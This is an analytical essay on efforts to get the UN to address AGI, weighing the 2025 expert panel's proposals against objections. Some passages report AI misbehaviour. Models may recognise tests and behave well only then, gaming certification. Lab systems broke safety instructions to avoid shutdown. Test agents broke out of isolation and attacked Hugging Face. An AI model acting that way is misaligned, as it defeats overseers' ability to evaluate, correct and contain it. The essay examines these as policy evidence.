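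The Council of Presidents took up the subject at its 2024 meeting in Seoul and called for a panel of AGI experts. The panel had nine members, including Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of China. It reported to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025 and published its report in May.

The panel's terms of reference determined much of its conclusion in advance. They required the panel to stress the urgency of AGI and described a special session as probably the quickest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. The report is therefore good evidence of how nine well-informed people would argue that AGI is urgent. Nobody asked the panel to consider whether AGI deserves more attention than other risks, so the report is not the result of an open inquiry into that question.

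The panel submitted its report to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). By November 2025, there had been briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the Assembly's President, and the report was available in nine languages.

The third attempt was the Club of Rome letter of March 2026. Most of its 43 signatories, including the economist Kate Raworth, work on sustainability, economics or futures studies. The signatories asked the UN to send the 2025 report to all member states, brief them on it and then hold the special session. They also wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI to form a working group on governing AGI, and complained that the panel's terms of reference did not reflect the urgency of the subject.

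### An observatory, a certificate, a convention and a study

The 2025 report lists four proposals for the special session to consider.

A global AGI observatory would track research and development and give governments early warning of threats to AI security. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. Its main difficulty would be access to information, because government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). An observatory that relied on published information could easily miss an AGI that a company was keeping secret, which is when a warning would matter most.

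An international certification system would identify good practice and certify that an AGI was secure, under control, honest and aligned with human values. This is a sensible aim, but nobody yet knows how to verify these properties reliably. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well only during tests could earn a certificate it didn't deserve. Governments might then trust it more than an uncertified system.

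A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared goals and leaves the details to later agreements. The UN's 1992 climate convention works this way and led to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The proposed convention would sort AGI into tiers of risk. Lower tiers might need only common standards or licences, while joint international laboratories might handle the most dangerous research. The convention would also set red lines that developers must not cross, and tripwires, which are capabilities that would trigger a response if a system reached them. The climate example suggests that this approach is flexible but may be slow, since the Paris Agreement came 23 years after the 1992 convention.

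The last proposal is a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, perhaps one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The request is modest, and the panel acknowledges that governing AGI would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy. Yet the panel's conclusion lists "a dedicated AGI agency" as part of its approach, which seems to assume that the study will favour creating one.

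dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, reprints much of the report. David Wood, who writes the blog, supports the proposals but admits that he is pessimistic about whether the General Assembly will ever pay enough attention to them.

### How it became a warning from the UN

The Council of Presidents, founded in 1992, consists of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. It meets once a year to discuss how to advance the UN's goals and support the current president. It can't pass resolutions for the Assembly, set UN policy or bind any government. It has less power than Britain's House of Lords, to which Wood compares it, because the Lords can amend and delay laws.

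Some of the press missed the distinction. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* first said that the United Nations had warned about AGI, and named the Council only in the next sentence. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* similarly described a cautionary statement from the UN. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025), which credits NDTV, went further, describing a "powerful joint alert" and attributing the call for action to "the UN's top leadership".

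Neither the UN's member states nor its Secretary-General had endorsed the report, though readers of these articles could reasonably have believed that one of them had. The UN's own warnings about losing control of AI came later, from a different panel with a much broader membership.

### The UN's scientific panel

According to Fudan University, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 in August 2025, which created the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so they were not a response to the report on AGI.

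The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its task is to assess the evidence on AI without recommending policies. At the United Nations briefing that launched its first report, Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its scientific work. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel can't examine swarms of autonomous weapons controlled by AGI. According to the 2025 report, these swarms could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

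Glenn had low expectations, and in his slides of May 2026 he quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI and that its members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a possible result. He said the resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry.

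The preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, was closer to Glenn's concerns than Bengio had predicted. It mentions AGI only in passing, as one of the terms people have used for AI, but it does discuss loss of control. It finds that this risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

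Most of the report covers other topics, such as health care, jobs, surveillance, elections, child safety and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. Ressa told reporters that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on its contents. AGI's near-absence is therefore weak evidence that the members dismiss it. A claim that half of them strongly believed and the other half doubted would probably have been dropped in the negotiations.

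The panel also worked faster than the signatories of the Club of Rome letter had expected. It published its first results less than four months after the letter, although its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva that July, IISD reports, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Just before the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, the panel issued a short brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarises the brief's message as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

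### No special session so far

In May 2026 Glenn still listed the special session among the things member states might request. His other ideas were more letters from the Club of Rome, a group of willing countries to start studying an agency, and model licensing laws written through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments. These would let some governments act without waiting for the rest.

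AI was prominent at the Assembly in September, but as part of the ordinary annual debate. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports that Guterres called for AI to be developed at a responsible pace and for a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, to manage its risks. According to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI*, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had asked for mandatory safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China did not join them. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. The article does not mention a special session on AGI.

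American opposition would not prevent a special session of the UN General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General must call one if a majority of members (97 of 193) ask for it, and no country has a veto. A session could produce a convention without American support, but the scientific panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so the convention would not bind most of the companies it was written for.

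### Will AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments face an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a powerful method is invented, companies still have to turn it into reliable products, and people have to change how they work to use them. This took decades with electricity, and they expect something similar with AI, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society will have time to notice and correct problems.

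The scientific panel's report contains evidence on both sides. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors, and computers followed a similar course. Danish data show almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages so far. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these figures include uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, that don't transform an economy.

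Slow adoption would delay AGI's effect on jobs, but it offers less protection against loss of control, because a system could escape from its developer before it had any customers. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products. The scientific panel cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. If AI transforms AI research first, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not prevent a sudden advance.

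Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control a capable system by limiting its access, monitoring it and securing the computers around it, even if they can't be sure of its goals. Much therefore depends on how well developers do these things, and recent evidence is not reassuring. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The incident shows that a leading company's precautions can fail before a product is in wide use, although it doesn't show that control is impossible, since people contained the agents afterwards.

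### Harm that people are doing now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later helped fund the Millennium Project's AGI study, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, objected publicly. They argued that speculation about powerful future minds draws attention away from exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and the concentration of power. In their view, these harms result from choices by people and companies, and describing AI as an independent agent helps them avoid responsibility.

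Their examples are now easier to support. The scientific panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Governments can act on both problems today without deciding whether AGI is possible.

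The objection also helps test the premise that AGI could do harm without human misuse. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still responsible for containing them. A law based on Glenn's phrase "without human involvement" could be too lenient on negligent developers.

The break-in supports Glenn in another respect, since it shows that AI systems can do damage nobody intended. But those agents were not AGI by most definitions. If present systems can cause this kind of harm, governments have a reason to act now on autonomous AI in general, and less reason to create a separate regime that applies only once a system counts as AGI.

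Whether AGI distracts from present harms depends on how much attention is available. At the UN, AGI has not crowded out other subjects. Loss of control takes up a small part of the scientific panel's preliminary report and, according to Bengio, the members' concern about present harms nearly kept it out. Many useful measures would serve both causes. Independent testing could detect biased translations as well as deceptive agents, and a duty to report serious incidents would cover both. The two causes would compete more directly if governments had to choose between funding a UN agency for AGI and funding, say, better translation for health workers.

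### Stronger evidence for climate change and war

In 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, rejected the comparison between AI and the gravest global risks. He named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as dangers to large parts of humanity, and wanted AI to develop faster because he expected it to help with all three. Glenn also expects AGI to help reverse global warming, but concludes that the world should govern AGI carefully so as not to lose that benefit.

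The evidence for climate change is much stronger than the evidence for a catastrophe caused by AGI. Scientists have long records of temperature and carbon dioxide, and the UN's climate panel said in 2021 that humans had unequivocally warmed the climate. Wars already happen, and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but nobody has observed an AGI. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked extreme weather above AI even over a ten-year horizon.

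Irreversibility doesn't set AGI apart either, since extinct species don't return and a melted ice sheet would take thousands of years to form again. The 2025 report describes a more specific danger, that people would lose the ability to correct their own mistakes. After a nuclear war or severe warming, the survivors could still try to rebuild, but under an AGI that resisted human control they might not be able to. If this could happen, it would be a serious reason to give AGI special weight. However, the report supports it mainly with examples of deception by present models, and deceiving a tester is far easier than permanently defeating every government.

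Supporters of putting AGI first can reply that waiting for evidence as good as climate science's would defeat the purpose. The scientific panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", because by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. The reply has merit, but it applies to any new danger, including engineered organisms and self-replicating machines, so it can't by itself show that AGI should come before them.

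The comparison also depends on what extra effort would achieve. Thousands of delegates attend the annual climate conferences, and one more team of negotiators would probably change little. The same team could be among the first to work on AGI. But if the United States continues to refuse any global agreement, the team might achieve nothing on AGI, while a small improvement in a climate agreement would still be worth having. A government could therefore consider climate change the better-proven danger and still spend its next million dollars on AGI, or the reverse.

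In his speech to the Assembly, Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about the climate, claiming that the same people had predicted global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traces this to a 2018 UN report on breaching the 1.5°C warming limit, which did not predict that everyone would die. Trump's claim is wrong, but it illustrates how exaggeration can hurt a cause. If Glenn tells politicians that losing control of AI is "inevitable" and it doesn't happen by the end of the 2030s, they may be slower to believe a better-founded warning.

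### Is nobody responsible?

This was the strongest premise in 2024 but is weaker now. That September, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* reported that the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but none that was truly global and comprehensive. The UN has since set up a permanent scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every country.

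Those bodies could do part of the proposed observatory's work. The panel already publishes briefs on urgent events, and its September brief covered a real failure of control within about two months of the event. Giving the panel a working group on AGI, as the Club of Rome letter suggested, would be much cheaper than founding an observatory.

However, nobody at the UN can inspect a laboratory or stop a dangerous system, so the premise is still true if "responsible" means having the power to intervene. The same gap exists for the powerful AI that companies already operate, which again supports stronger oversight of advanced AI as a whole.

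### Whose future is it?

Some of the most probing objections come from within futures studies. In *Colonizing the Future* (1993), Ziauddin Sardar argued that Western scholars, institutions and assumptions had come to dominate the field. He feared that they would present their own future as everyone's and leave other cultures only to adapt to it. Sohail Inayatullah later developed causal layered analysis, a method for examining the causes underlying a forecast, then the worldview behind them, and finally the myths and metaphors that make the forecast persuasive.

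Neither was writing about the campaign for AGI, but their questions apply to it. Glenn's argument relies heavily on comparing AI to a growing child, which assumes that AGI will develop into superintelligence. Someone who compared AI to a power station would expect it to stay where its owners put it, and would ask who owns it and who gets the electricity.

The two UN-related panels suggest that experts' priorities depend partly on where the experts come from. None of the nine experts on the AGI panel was listed as coming from Africa or South Asia. The scientific panel includes members from Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, India and Pakistan, among many other countries, and its report gives far more space to languages, inequality and dependence on foreign technology. Bengio sat on both panels. The panels also had different instructions, so membership can't explain the whole difference, but a list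 of global priorities might well look different if it were drawn up in Addis Ababa rather than Washington.

The best reply is that a catastrophe would also harm the countries left out of the discussion. If AGI could permanently escape human control, Ethiopians have as much reason to worry as Americans, and less chance to prevent it. The scientific panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. A special session of the General Assembly would give all of them a seat, which is a better argument for the session than the campaigners' claims about dates. Sirkka Heinonen, whose slides relayed the Finnish criticism of the Millennium Project's choice of experts, also signed the Club of Rome letter, so she evidently thought one could ask whose future is being discussed and still want the UN to discuss AGI.

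Which countries are represented is likely to affect the proposed solutions more than the assessment of the risk. A country without advanced AI companies might support only a treaty that guaranteed it access to the benefits. It might also suspect that a licensing system would restrict the technology to those who already have it.

### "Half of AI researchers"

To support his case, Glenn writes in the Club of Rome article and again in his 2026 slides that half of the AI researchers surveyed by the "Center for Human Technology" see a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI.

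He appears to mean the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit whose founders popularised the figure in a 2023 talk called *The AI Dilemma*. The research group AI Impacts, not the Center, conducted the survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It contacted about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied.

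AI Impacts put different questions to different respondents, and only 162 people answered the one about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 of them answered 10% or more.

Glenn's version leaves out disempowerment. A respondent who thought people would survive but permanently lose power to AI could have answered 20% while putting the chance of extinction at only 1%. The question also set no deadline, so the answers are not estimates of the risk this decade.

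The low response rate is another reason for caution. If researchers who were worried about extinction were twice as likely to reply as the others, then even if half of the respondents were worried, only a third of those contacted would be. Worried researchers could instead have been less likely to reply, and nobody knows which is true.

Other respondents in the same survey estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment for any reason, and their median was only 5%. This should have been the higher figure, because it includes deliberate misuse as well as every case in which people fail to control AI. Chance differences between the two groups could explain the result, as could people's tendency to find an event more believable when given a cause for it. The same tendency makes detailed scenarios persuasive.

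A much larger survey by AI Impacts in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, produced similar medians. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Glenn's figure is near the top of that range, and he could cite the range instead without weakening his argument, because even a third of researchers giving such an outcome a 10% chance would be alarming in any other industry.
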